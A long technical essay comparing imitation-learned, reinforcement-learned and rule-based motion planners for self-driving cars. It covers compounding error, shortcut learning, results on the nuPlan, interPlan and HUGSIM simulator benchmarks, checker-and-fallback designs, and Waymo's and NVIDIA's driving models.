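Letting a half-trained network drive a real car so that an expert can correct it is slow and dangerous. Bansal and colleagues looked for another way to get similar examples. They trained their network on about 30 million examples of real driving, roughly 60 days' worth, and gave it an overhead drawing of the scene so that it didn't have to interpret camera images. The network still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

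Their main remedy was to alter the recordings. In a stretch of normal driving, they moved the car up to half a metre out of place, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. The original recordings contained no collisions, so imitation alone gave the network little direct information about avoiding them. Some of the altered paths did contain collisions, and they added penalties for overlapping another vehicle or leaving the road. On a random half of the examples, they switched off imitation and trained only on these penalties and a few related measures.

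They tested each addition in simulation. In 20 variations of a drive that began off-centre on a curve, the network that had only imitated never recovered. With disturbed examples alone, it recovered in the slower half of the variations. The versions with the added penalties and less weight on imitation recovered in all of them. With a parked car ahead, the final version collided in 10% of variations and the others in about half. Some variations began so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the parked car.

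Bansal and colleagues ran the final version of their learned planner on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. They wrote that it was "not yet fully competitive" with established motion planning, and that it sometimes became over-aggressive in new and rare situations, for example by trying to pass a slow vehicle. This supports the argument less well than a cautious failure would have, because a planner that becomes more aggressive in unfamiliar situations is brittle, even if its average driving has improved.

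### Is compounding error inevitable?

Later theory has shown that the gap between the network's performance and the expert's need not grow as T², although it has also found a worse case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied plain imitation in which the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. They proved that the gap grows only in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the network uses one set of parameters throughout. Under those conditions, correcting the network on the states it reaches itself can't, in general, improve on this.

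Human drivers don't fit the first condition well, because two people, or one person on different days, may respond differently to the same gap in traffic. Foster and colleagues found that when experts' choices vary, error can again grow with the square of the drive's length, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that u measures.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) also point out, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, that the reassuring results assume a network can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so the network is nearly always slightly wrong. They proved that for some control problems, the error of a smooth, predictable imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple and the system settles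 by itself after a disturbance.

The proof uses two hypothetical machines that respond differently to the same commands. The recordings of the expert don't contain enough information to tell which machine produced them. A network that copies the expert well on the recordings will destabilise one of the two machines, and small errors will then compound. In a simulation of such a problem, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned controller, because the machine was stable when left alone.

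These are deliberately hard cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary driving is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation works well if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. This probably helps explain why disturbed recordings were so useful at Waymo, because human drivers who keep to the middle of the lane provide poor examples of how to recover from drifting out of it.

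### Copying the wrong thing

A network can also score well in training by learning the wrong pattern. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. If the recording has 300 moments of braking followed by 300 of accelerating, a network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. It scores almost perfectly on the recording, but a real car under its control would never start moving.

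Several past images can show a network how fast other cars are moving, which a single image can't, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing. Wen and colleagues note that, in several earlier studies, networks given a longer history predicted recorded driving better but drove worse. Their own experiments used six simulated robots. In every task, the imitating network's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was, and some robots never started moving. They trained a second network to detect information about the previous action in the first network, and used it to help remove that information. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with stop signs. Their network could learn to stop only when the car was already slowing down, so they hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

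A network can use the car's own speed as a similar shortcut. In recorded driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later. Codevilla and colleagues found that their network learned to associate low speed with staying put, and sometimes failed to set off again even when the way was clear, which they called the inertia problem. It caused a larger share of failures as they added more training data, because the new data contained the same misleading pattern. To reduce the problem, they trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. This improved driving considerably, but some cars still got stuck.

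People may also respond to the same situation in different, equally good ways. Suppose a sofa lies in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. If training minimises the squared distance between the network's single path and the drivers' paths, the best path is their average, which runs straight into the sofa. Using plain distance instead doesn't solve this, because with an even split every path between the two human ones scores equally well. Averaging speeds can also be dangerous. If half the drivers wait behind a van and half pass it at 6 metres per second, the averaged response is to move into the oncoming lane at 3 metres per second.

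A rule-based planner would avoid this error because it compares whole candidate paths and rejects those that would hit something. It has no advantage if the perception system missed the sofa.

### What newer training methods changed

By 2025 and 2026, researchers had answers to several of these problems. Perhaps the most direct one addresses the averaging problem by having the network consider several possible paths instead of producing just one. *Map-World* (2025) describes several planners that do this. VADv2 assigns probabilities to a large fixed list of possible paths. DiffusionDrive starts with a set of typical paths and adjusts them to the scene by removing artificial noise in a few steps. Either planner can rate paths to the left and right of the sofa highly and a path through it poorly.

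These lists bring back some of the dependence on human foresight. *Map-World* objects that many such methods rely on typical paths and selection components that designers fixed in advance, which limits the variety of their output. A list drawn from ordinary driving may contain no path for reversing out of a blocked street. Researchers also still build on single-path planners. *PRISM* (2026), for example, builds on VAD, the predecessor of VADv2, and criticises its training for treating uncertain situations as if they had one definite reading.

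*Action chunking* has become popular in robotics as a way to limit compounding error. The network outputs a short sequence of actions, and the machine carries out all of them before it runs the network again, so small errors have fewer chances to feed back into the network's input. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, sequences of four and eight actions reduced the growth of errors, and a network that chose among varied actions also did better than plain imitation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines action chunking with recordings made by deliberately departing from the expert's usual path.

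At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 35 km/h travels nearly 8 metres without responding to anything new. A planner can avoid much of this delay by producing a path several seconds long and replacing it many times a second, but then the network's errors can feed back again. It is unclear how much of the benefit of chunking remains. Unlike the machines in the favourable experiments, a car that strays from the middle of its lane doesn't drift back if left alone.

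In reinforcement learning, a network practises in a simulator where its own errors affect what happens next, so its training includes the states it actually reaches. It doesn't copy human actions, which removes the copycat problem and the averaging of different drivers. Bansal and colleagues guessed in 2018 that thorough exploration of rare situations in simulation would be the key to further progress, and the now common sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning follows much the same idea.

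The difficulty then lies in designing the simulator and the reward. A network can't practise avoiding a hazard that the simulator doesn't contain, and it isn't trained to follow a convention that the reward leaves out. Smirnova and colleagues tested whether eight standard planners could obey a traffic sign and still reach the destination. Some followed hand-written rules, one imitated an expert and two were trained by reinforcement learning. None of the eight succeeded in more than 9% of cases. Newer methods have weakened the objection that planners trained by imitation can't recover from small errors, but somebody still has to think of the hazards and conventions the car should handle.

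### Can a fleet supply the missing cases?

A fleet can record far more driving than engineers can look at, so software has to choose the clips. It may save the seconds around hard braking, a sharp swerve or a driver takeover. It may also search for named events such as roadworks, or for images unlike most of the others. Waymo's researchers built the data set described earlier in a similar way, with human reviewers checking what the filters found.

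Recordings of human driving can need little labelling, because they already contain both the scene and the driver's response to it. For this reason, Codevilla and colleagues thought imitation learning could scale with the size of the fleet. Takeovers are particularly useful because they show a person correcting the software after it drove into a situation it couldn't handle. Such a clip resembles a DAgger example collected on a public road, but takeover data are messier than DAgger's because drivers intervene for many reasons and may react late.

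When a driverless robotaxi handles a situation badly, the recording contains the bad driving and no better alternative. Someone has to supply one, for example by marking a better path or rebuilding the scene in a simulator. Smirnova and colleagues got such examples by running their eight hybrid planners through 23,200 simulated scenes and keeping up to two of the best successful drives from each scene. After further training on these 36,828 drives, one learned planner's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

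That is strong evidence that the right examples can fill a gap. It also counts slightly against the argument, because the good driving came from planners with hand-written rules, and the researchers knew in advance which signs they wanted the network to obey. The network could learn the missing cases once people had identified them and worked out the correct response.

More driving data without this selection can help very little. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and most of their best results came from 10 hours. They concluded that extra hours mainly repeated simple behaviour and added variety too slowly. Their small simulated towns made this worse, so the 10-hour figure does not apply to a fleet that drives across a continent. The same problem can still occur there, though.

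A recording also contains only what its drivers do. Codevilla and colleagues' rule-based expert never overtook other vehicles, so even a million hours of its driving would include no example of passing a double-parked van. Data from human fleets has a milder version of this gap, because careful drivers seldom get into the situations a network most needs to learn to escape.

Koopman's heavy-tail argument, covered in the previous section, is the strongest objection to relying on a fleet. The objection is much weaker if the network can learn about many related situations from one new example, but it can do that only if it learns the structure they share. The fleet's examples are therefore much more useful to a network that already generalises well, so the fourth premise can't make up for a weakness in the third.

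The selection step can also miss rare situations. Suppose a car passes close to a person it never detected. Nobody brakes or takes over, and the software's record shows an empty road. A trigger that depends on the car's reactions or its list of objects would not save the clip, although that clip might be the most valuable of the day.

### Will testing find what remains?

Which network does better depends on the kind of test. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained only to imitate with their final version. In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only network's paths were closer to the human ones, but the final version did far better in closed-loop simulation. The copycat networks would also do well in an open-loop test. Developers who chose software by its accuracy on recordings could therefore pick the version that drives worse.

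Closed-loop tests avoid this error, but their results apply only to the network tested. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same design repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One network tended to run into the back of other vehicles, while another crashed less but often stopped unnecessarily. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the differences, but they stayed large in dense traffic.

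Retraining can therefore change a network's behaviour even without the forgetting described in the previous section. An engineer who edits a rule can at least look up which other code uses it.

Tests would matter less if the network could detect an unfamiliar situation and slow down, but a standard network produces a path for any input. Many planners give each candidate path a score, then convert the scores into percentages using a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. In a strange scene where every option is bad, the scores might be −8, −9 and −10, but the percentages would be the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the percentages don't show that all the options are bad.

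The raw scores aren't a reliable warning either. Training adjusts them for scenes in the data and leaves them largely uncontrolled elsewhere, so a network may give a high score to a poor path in a scene unlike its training data. Engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. But networks trained on the same recordings may all have learned the same shortcut, and their high scores would then agree even where the shortcut fails. This helps explain the over-confidence that Koopman complained of.

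A search-based planner has a modest advantage here. If every candidate path fails its collision check, the software can report this, and the car can slow down or ask for help. But it doesn't warn about a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

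## Simulator tests of rule-based and learned planners

Several research groups have tested learned and hand-written planners in the same simulated situations. These tests are the most direct comparison of the two kinds of planner, but a planner's rank can change with the scoring method or with how the other simulated cars behave.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

An open-loop test compares a planner's path with the path a human driver took in a recording. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a deliberately crude learned planner, PDM-Open. It received the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movement, but no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. It still got the best open-loop score of the planners they tested, 86 out of 100. When it drove in simulation, it scored only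 about 50.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead that is more than twenty years old, scored only 38 in the open-loop test but 76 or 77 at driving. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which sharply lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its usual value, its open-loop score rose by 10 points and its driving score fell by up to 23.

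Changing the definition of a collision can reverse an open-loop result. Look compared the learned planner of UniAD, an end-to-end research system, with a textbook planner on nuScenes recordings. The textbook planner's paths collided more often than UniAD's by one common measure (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often by a stricter one (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the collisions under the common measure came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the measure put its outline in the wrong place.

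### PDM-Closed and the 2023 result

Dauner and colleagues ran their tests in nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario starts from a recorded moment, and the planner then controls one car for 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the IDM formula. The planner gets a detailed map and the true position of everything around it, so the tests don't include perception errors.

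The driving score is a weighted average multiplied by penalties. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, list the weights as 5 for keeping a safe time margin before any collision, 4 for progress, and 1 each for comfort and the speed limit. A car that is perfect except for making half the expected progress gets (5 + 2 + 1 + 1)/11, or about 82 out of 100. A car that causes a collision with another vehicle usually gets zero.

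IDM sets the car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, s\* is 10 metres and the car is moving at half its target speed. With a gap of 20 metres, it accelerates at about 0.7 m/s². With a gap of 5 metres, it brakes at about 3 m/s².

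PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Dauner and colleagues built on this formula, works in three stages:

1. It generates 15 proposals by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and along lines one metre to either side.
2. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction.
3. It scores the simulated drives for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

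On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, the rule-based planners PDM-Closed and plain IDM scored 92 and 77 with reactive traffic. The best learned planner scored 72. These results contradicted the usual argument for learned planners, that hand-written ones generalise poorly.

A version of PDM-Closed with an added neural network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which also required a good open-loop score. In the final version of this hybrid, the network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but had no effect on the driving scores, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path.

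PDM-Closed had some advantage in the test because its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own. It chose among its proposals by nearly the same standard that the simulator applied. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's creators, also warned that IDM-based planners may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding traffic follows IDM too. The similar scoring function probably explains only a small part of the lead, because one of Look's textbook planners, which uses its own cost function, scored 90.0 on Val14 with replayed traffic, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

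Learned planners have since caught up on these ordinary scenarios, erasing PDM-Closed's 20-point lead. Look lists a score of 91.3 for CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning that also appeared in the traffic-sign test. Scores on Val14 are now too high to distinguish good planners well.

### When other traffic behaves more realistically

Researchers therefore turned to harder scenarios, including Test14-hard, a set of nuPlan scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them. PDM-Closed's score of 75.2 on this set isn't good evidence against rule-based planning in general, because any planner will look weak on a test built from its own failures. Look's textbook planner scored 79.3 on the same set with reactive traffic.

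*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) changed the traffic instead. IDM cars respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, so one turning across a junction will not make room for the test car. In *nuPlan-R*, a network trained to reproduce real traffic controls the cars that interact most with the test car, and these cars sometimes give way or steer slightly aside.

With the new traffic, PDM-Closed's score on Test14-hard fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the score of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On a random sample of scenarios, PDM-Closed's lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2.

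Peng and colleagues conclude that simple traffic had inflated the rule-based planners' scores, and they are probably right. A replay of the human driver's own path scored only 68.8 on Test14-hard among IDM cars, against 85.9 among the new ones, which suggests that IDM traffic differs greatly from what happened on the road. But the new traffic may favor imitation planners, because it behaves much like the recordings they learned from, just as IDM traffic behaves much as PDM-Closed assumes. Not every learned planner gained, though, and one that takes an overhead image of the scene as input scored slightly lower in both sets.

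### Adding rare situations: interPlan

Ordinary recordings contain few crash scenes or blocked lanes. The interPlan benchmark creates such situations in nuPlan scenarios by adding road users and obstacles or changing the car's destination. It has eight types of situation, and the table gives Fan and colleagues' results for four of them.

| Planner | Overall | Construction | Accident | Jaywalker | Overtaking |
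|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 9 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Pluto (learned) | 48 | 54 | 9 | 56 | 17 |
| Diffusion-ES (learned, with search) | 57 | 71 | 51 | 13 | 52 |
| SAH-Drive (hybrid) | 64 | 72 | 44 | 47 | 78 |

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it stays stopped behind a crashed or illegally parked vehicle. Diffusion-ES uses a network to generate many different paths and improves them by repeated search. It gets around obstacles far more often than PDM-Closed but hits pedestrians who appear suddenly. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between cautious rules and opportunistic learning. That contrast fits these two planners better than the whole table, since Diffusion Planner did badly with both jaywalkers and obstacles. Diffusion-ES also needs about five seconds to plan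 a path, which is far too slow for a real car.

Fan and colleagues' system, SAH-Drive, switches between PDM-Closed and a small network based on how well each one's proposals score. The network controlled the car for 7% of an ordinary junction scenario and 43% of an overtaking scenario. When they ran the rule-based half alone, it scored 29 with jaywalkers, whereas PDM-Closed scored 48 in the main comparison. The two should be nearly the same planner, so a gap this large is a reason not to read much into moderate differences within one category.

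More ordinary driving data helped little. STR2, a network with 800 million parameters trained on the full nuPlan data set, scored 93 on Val14 but only 46 on interPlan, four points above PDM-Closed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rare situations in nuPlan's recordings. Another thousand trips in normal traffic would add few examples of a car going around a crash, for instance. SAH-Drive's score fell as its training data grew, from 65 with 8 gigabytes to 61 with 41 and 59 with 76.

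This resembles Codevilla and colleagues' finding that extra hours mostly repeated simple behaviour, but Fan and colleagues suspect that SAH-Drive's network, with only 284,000 parameters, was too small for the larger data sets. Doubling the network's width also lowered its score, from 64 to 56. The six-point fall may therefore have little to do with what the extra recordings contained.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of PDM-Closed's trouble to its route search, which runs only once, at the start of a scenario, and never adds a neighbouring lane. The paper's planner, RAD, repeats the search at every step and includes the lanes on either side, even those for oncoming traffic. When it detects a blockage, it also reduces the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or driving against the normal direction. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, 30 points more than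 PDM-Closed.

Earlier planners thus did poorly on interPlan in large part because they couldn't change lanes, which engineers could fix without a learned planner. RAD does take some of its candidate paths from clusters of recorded human driving, however, so it isn't purely hand-written. Ghosh and colleagues also designed it after interPlan came out and knew which situations the rules had to cover, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle obstructions that nobody had listed.

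Ghosh and colleagues' learned planner, LAD, builds on a language model and can describe in words what it is doing. It scored 40 on interPlan, and adding it to RAD raised RAD's score from 72 to 74. Ghosh and colleagues present LAD as the best learned planner on interPlan, but Fan and colleagues list higher scores for Pluto and Diffusion-ES. They disagree partly because Ghosh and colleagues count Pluto as a hybrid, rather than a learned planner, when it uses its rule-based scorer.

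Some of a learned planner's deficit in nuPlan may come from the simulator's controller rather than from planning. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the standard controller with a better one, LAD's score on Val14 rose from 78.4 to 82.5.

### Planning with imperfect perception: HUGSIM

In every nuPlan result, the planner is given the exact position of everything around it. HUGSIM, the simulator in Look's main experiment, instead reconstructs streets from recorded drives and generates the images the test car's cameras would capture wherever it goes, so the planner has to work with the perception network's usual mistakes. It also inserts cars into the scene. A run ends at the first collision, and the score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of safety and comfort measures along the way.

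Look froze UniAD's perception and forecasting and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. These combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. Over 436 scenarios in the HUGSIM simulator, UniAD's learned planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best, a hybrid A\* path search followed by numerical optimisation of the car's movements, scored 41.8. Look had not tuned any of the textbook planners for HUGSIM.

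The table shows where the best textbook planner gained, with one standard error.

| What the inserted car does | Gain in points | Textbook planner's score | Learned planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers at the test car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| No car inserted | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Drives the same way | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Crosses the road | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
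| Comes towards the test car | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Stands still | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |

A planner could score well here simply by driving slowly and reaching hazards later. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per step than the learned one, but fourteen of them also covered less of the route. The best planner started more slowly than UniAD's, but caution alone doesn't explain its lead, because it gained 14.6 points in the scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 where it was much slower.

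Look also used the swap to find which part of UniAD caused its crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. Both planners hit a car in another 131, and in the remaining 20 the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but didn't finish the route.

The 131 shared crashes don't show that perception was at fault. UniAD may have missed the car, both planners may have chosen badly, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Giving both planners the true positions of the other cars would help separate these causes, but Look leaves that test to future work. The 31 also need careful interpretation. Both planners used the same perception network, but after they had driven differently for a few seconds, the network received camera images from different positions.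 It may have detected a car in one run and missed it in the other.

HUGSIM has gaps that probably favour the textbook planners. It inserts only cars, so it doesn't test how a planner reacts to an added pedestrian or a fallen load. It also ignores driving direction, so it doesn't penalise swerving into the oncoming lane. In nuPlan, which does penalise this, the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14, compared with 90.0 for the textbook planner that followed the mapped route. Many of HUGSIM's 436 scenarios are variants of the same scenes, so the standard errors are too small.

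UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned models do better. WA-JEPA, from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of every textbook planner, but it trailed the best of them in the second-hardest of HUGSIM's four tiers (30.6 against 34.8). WA-JEPA doesn't run on UniAD's perception, so its lead may come from better perception, better planning or both. Look also lists 48.7 for DriveZero-Scale and 54.7 for TerraTransfer++, two other 2026 models, on different versions of the simulator. UniAD's score varies between 25.7 and 34.5 across versions, so these comparisons are rough. Nobody has yet tried a textbook planner on the perception of one of these stronger models.

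### Obeying traffic signs

TrafficSignBench, a traffic-sign test by Smirnova and colleagues, checks whether planners follow road conventions when breaking them would save distance or time. For example, the forbidden road may be the shorter one, or a line of cars with priority may reach the junction just as the test car does.

The standard planners, which nearly always failed this test, had no explicit access to the sign rules. Variants of IDM did best, but IDM is rule-based only because it has a rule for following the car ahead. The problem was largely invisible in ordinary driving measures. CaRL reached its destination in 74% of drives, but it both reached its destination and obeyed the sign in only 2.9%.

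Writing the sign rules into the planners as constraints raised their success rates to between 64% and 80%, compared with 72.3% for the retrained PlanT-2. To check whether PlanT-2 had learned to use the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid each sign's identity from the network in 580 of the test drives. Its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. It still complied at every pedestrian crossing, apparently because the road markings and the pedestrians gave it enough information.

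After the training, PlanT-2's collision rate fell from 43% to 12% and it reached its destination more often, although it also drove more slowly. This is one of the clearer cases of training reducing failures without causing others in the same test. The test used new roads but the same signs as the training. The simulator also gave the planners each sign's identity, so the test didn't include the difficulty of recognising signs through a camera.

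### Do the two kinds of planner fail in different places?

Look describes the failures of learned and textbook planners as partly complementary, but the evidence from HUGSIM is mixed. The textbook planner hit far fewer standing cars but left its route more often in turns. Against cars that steered at it, its largest losses came when UniAD's faster planner had already driven past before the other car arrived. Look attributes this to timing, so it is weak evidence of the learned planner's skill. The newer DriveZero-Scale scored 27.6 in the tier made up mostly of such cars, about twice the textbook planner's 13.0, but did worse in the tier below. These results would be a better example of complementary strengths if both planners had run on the same version of the simulator.

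If two planners fail in different situations, a system that picks the right one each time should beat both. Fan and colleagues tried this by combining PDM-Closed with PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 75 alone, PlanTF scored 61, and the combination scored 80. PlanTF must have handled some situations in which PDM-Closed failed. However, the scenarios in this test were chosen because PDM-Closed did badly in them, so adding a second planner would help most there. On Val14, which represents ordinary driving, the combination scored 78 and PDM-Closed alone scored 92, so the switch evidently handed control to the weaker planner too often.

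## Designs that combine learned driving with rules and reasoning

Fan and colleagues combined two complete planners by switching between them. In a more common design, a network proposes every path and a separate part of the software can reject its proposals. Some newer systems also include a model that describes the scene in words before it outputs a path.

### Propose, check, fall back

A system of this kind repeats four steps several times a second:

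1. The network outputs several candidate paths with a score for each. A path is a list of positions for the next few seconds.
2. The checker moves the car's outline along each path and compares it with the forecast positions of everything nearby. It rejects paths that lead to a collision, and paths too sharp for the car to follow at that speed.
3. It compares the remaining paths with the traffic rules, such as red lights and solid lines.
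4. The car follows the highest-scoring path that passed. If none passed, it uses a fallback that engineers chose in advance, such as braking in its lane.

Suppose the car could pass the double-parked van by spending 6 seconds in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, while another car approaches at 14 metres per second from 100 metres away. In 6 seconds the two cars would cover 30 and 84 metres, a total of 114, so they would meet before the first car was back in its lane. A network that copied impatient drivers might still give this path its highest score, but the checker would reject it and the car would wait.

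The same checker can also block the only sensible move. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second when an oncoming car, at the same speed, drifts into its lane 60 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in 2 seconds, but the other car would hit it about 1.3 seconds after it stops. The network proposes steering two metres to the side, onto an empty grass verge. If the checker forbids leaving the road, it rejects this path, and the car brakes instead and is hit. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise automatic driving scores for heavily penalising leaving the road even when doing so avoids an emergency.

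Engineers can fix this by ranking the violations, so that leaving the road counts as less serious than a head-on collision. But then the checker no longer sets a firm limit, and a false detection of an oncoming car could send the self-driving car onto the verge.

### Waymo's design

Waymo described its version in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) presents the post as an attempt to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets.

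The design centres on a large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its Sensor Fusion Encoder quickly combines camera, lidar (laser scanner) and radar readings into a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can carry details outside any defined category. A vision-language model (VLM), a network that handles both images and text, processes unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. The World Decoder uses the output of both parts to forecast what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car, along with signals for checking those paths.

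Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes past it may be clear, so a system that checked only for collisions would let the car drive by. The VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

Waymo trains the whole model together, so its system is end-to-end by Guan and colleagues' broad definition. It also keeps structured signals between the parts, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. A checker can compare a path with a list of objects far more easily than with an embedding. Waymo uses the same signals to run simulations efficiently and to grade driving automatically.

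The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce its behaviour. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the student model's paths against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as "AI-based", uses techniques that include reinforcement learning. A common argument for a checker is that engineers can read its rules, but this argument is weaker if the checker is partly learned.

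Waymo avoids a pure end-to-end system mainly because people can't easily tell how one reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, added in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. Waymo also doesn't want to return to many small hand-designed modules, an approach it calls "modular spaghetti" in its 2026 post.

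Wayve, a British competitor, trains a single network for the whole driving task. It argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's two posts explain why it chose its design, but they don't show that the design is safer because they don't test it against a pure end-to-end one.

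The posts also leave out what the car does after the validation layer rejects a path, how often the layer rejects paths, and how often it rejects a good one. Without these rates, outsiders can't tell whether the network drives well by itself or needs frequent correction. Waymo doesn't disclose how much hand-written code remains, or whether the layer has its own perception.

### When the driver and the checker miss the same thing

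A checker that shares the network's perception can miss far more dangerous paths than one with its own. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. Now suppose half of the dangerous proposals occur because perception missed an object, and the checker relies on the same perception. The checker catches none of that half, so a dangerous path gets through about once every 19,800 miles.

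*AXE* (2026) describes a planner built for a simulator competition. The paper reports that the filter relies on the planner's own forward-looking perception, so it can accept a path that conflicts with an undetected object or a vehicle behind the car.

The checker is still useful against the other half of the dangerous proposals, which come from bad planning, as did some of the crashes in Look's tests. Engineers can also send sensor data to the checker separately. Lidar can show that something solid is in the lane even if no network recognises it, although spray or steam may then cause needless braking. Waymo's cars carry lidar, but its World Decoder both generates paths and supplies signals for checking them, so the driver and the checker probably share some errors.

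### Driving models that reason in words

A checker can reject a bad path, but it can't interpret a police officer's wave. In 2024 Waymo researchers introduced EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Gemini. Xu and colleagues describe how it treated planning, object detection and road layout estimation as language tasks, and could reason in words before giving a path. The researchers hoped that a model with broad knowledge of the world would interpret scenes that are rare in driving data.

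Waymo's current design uses a vision-language model (VLM) only to give hints to the faster parts of the system. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and don't judge space well enough on their own.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models output both a path and a written explanation. NVIDIA (2026) launched the first one in January, intending developers to use it to train smaller models, not to run it in a car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), released in August, has about 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations. Most of its parameters are in the part that interprets the video and writes the explanation. A smaller part converts the model's internal representation into 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

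The latest driving release is Alpamayo 2 Edge, from November 2026, which has 2 billion parameters and can run on a car's computer. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model reasons in words only when necessary. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to path. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.6 metres in 190 milliseconds.

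NVIDIA ran its own tests of Alpamayo 2 Super on difficult scenes:

| Test | Alpamayo 2 Super | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path, best of six attempts (1,434 samples; lower is better) | 0.911 m | 0.916 m |
| Quality of reasoning (higher is better) | 0.433 | 0.414 |
| Closed-loop driving score (913 scenes; higher is better) | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 1.37 ± 0.10 |

The newer model's paths were only 5 millimetres closer to the recorded ones, and the error margins on the driving scores overlap, so these results are weak evidence that it drives better. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on the reasoning test, higher than either Alpamayo model.

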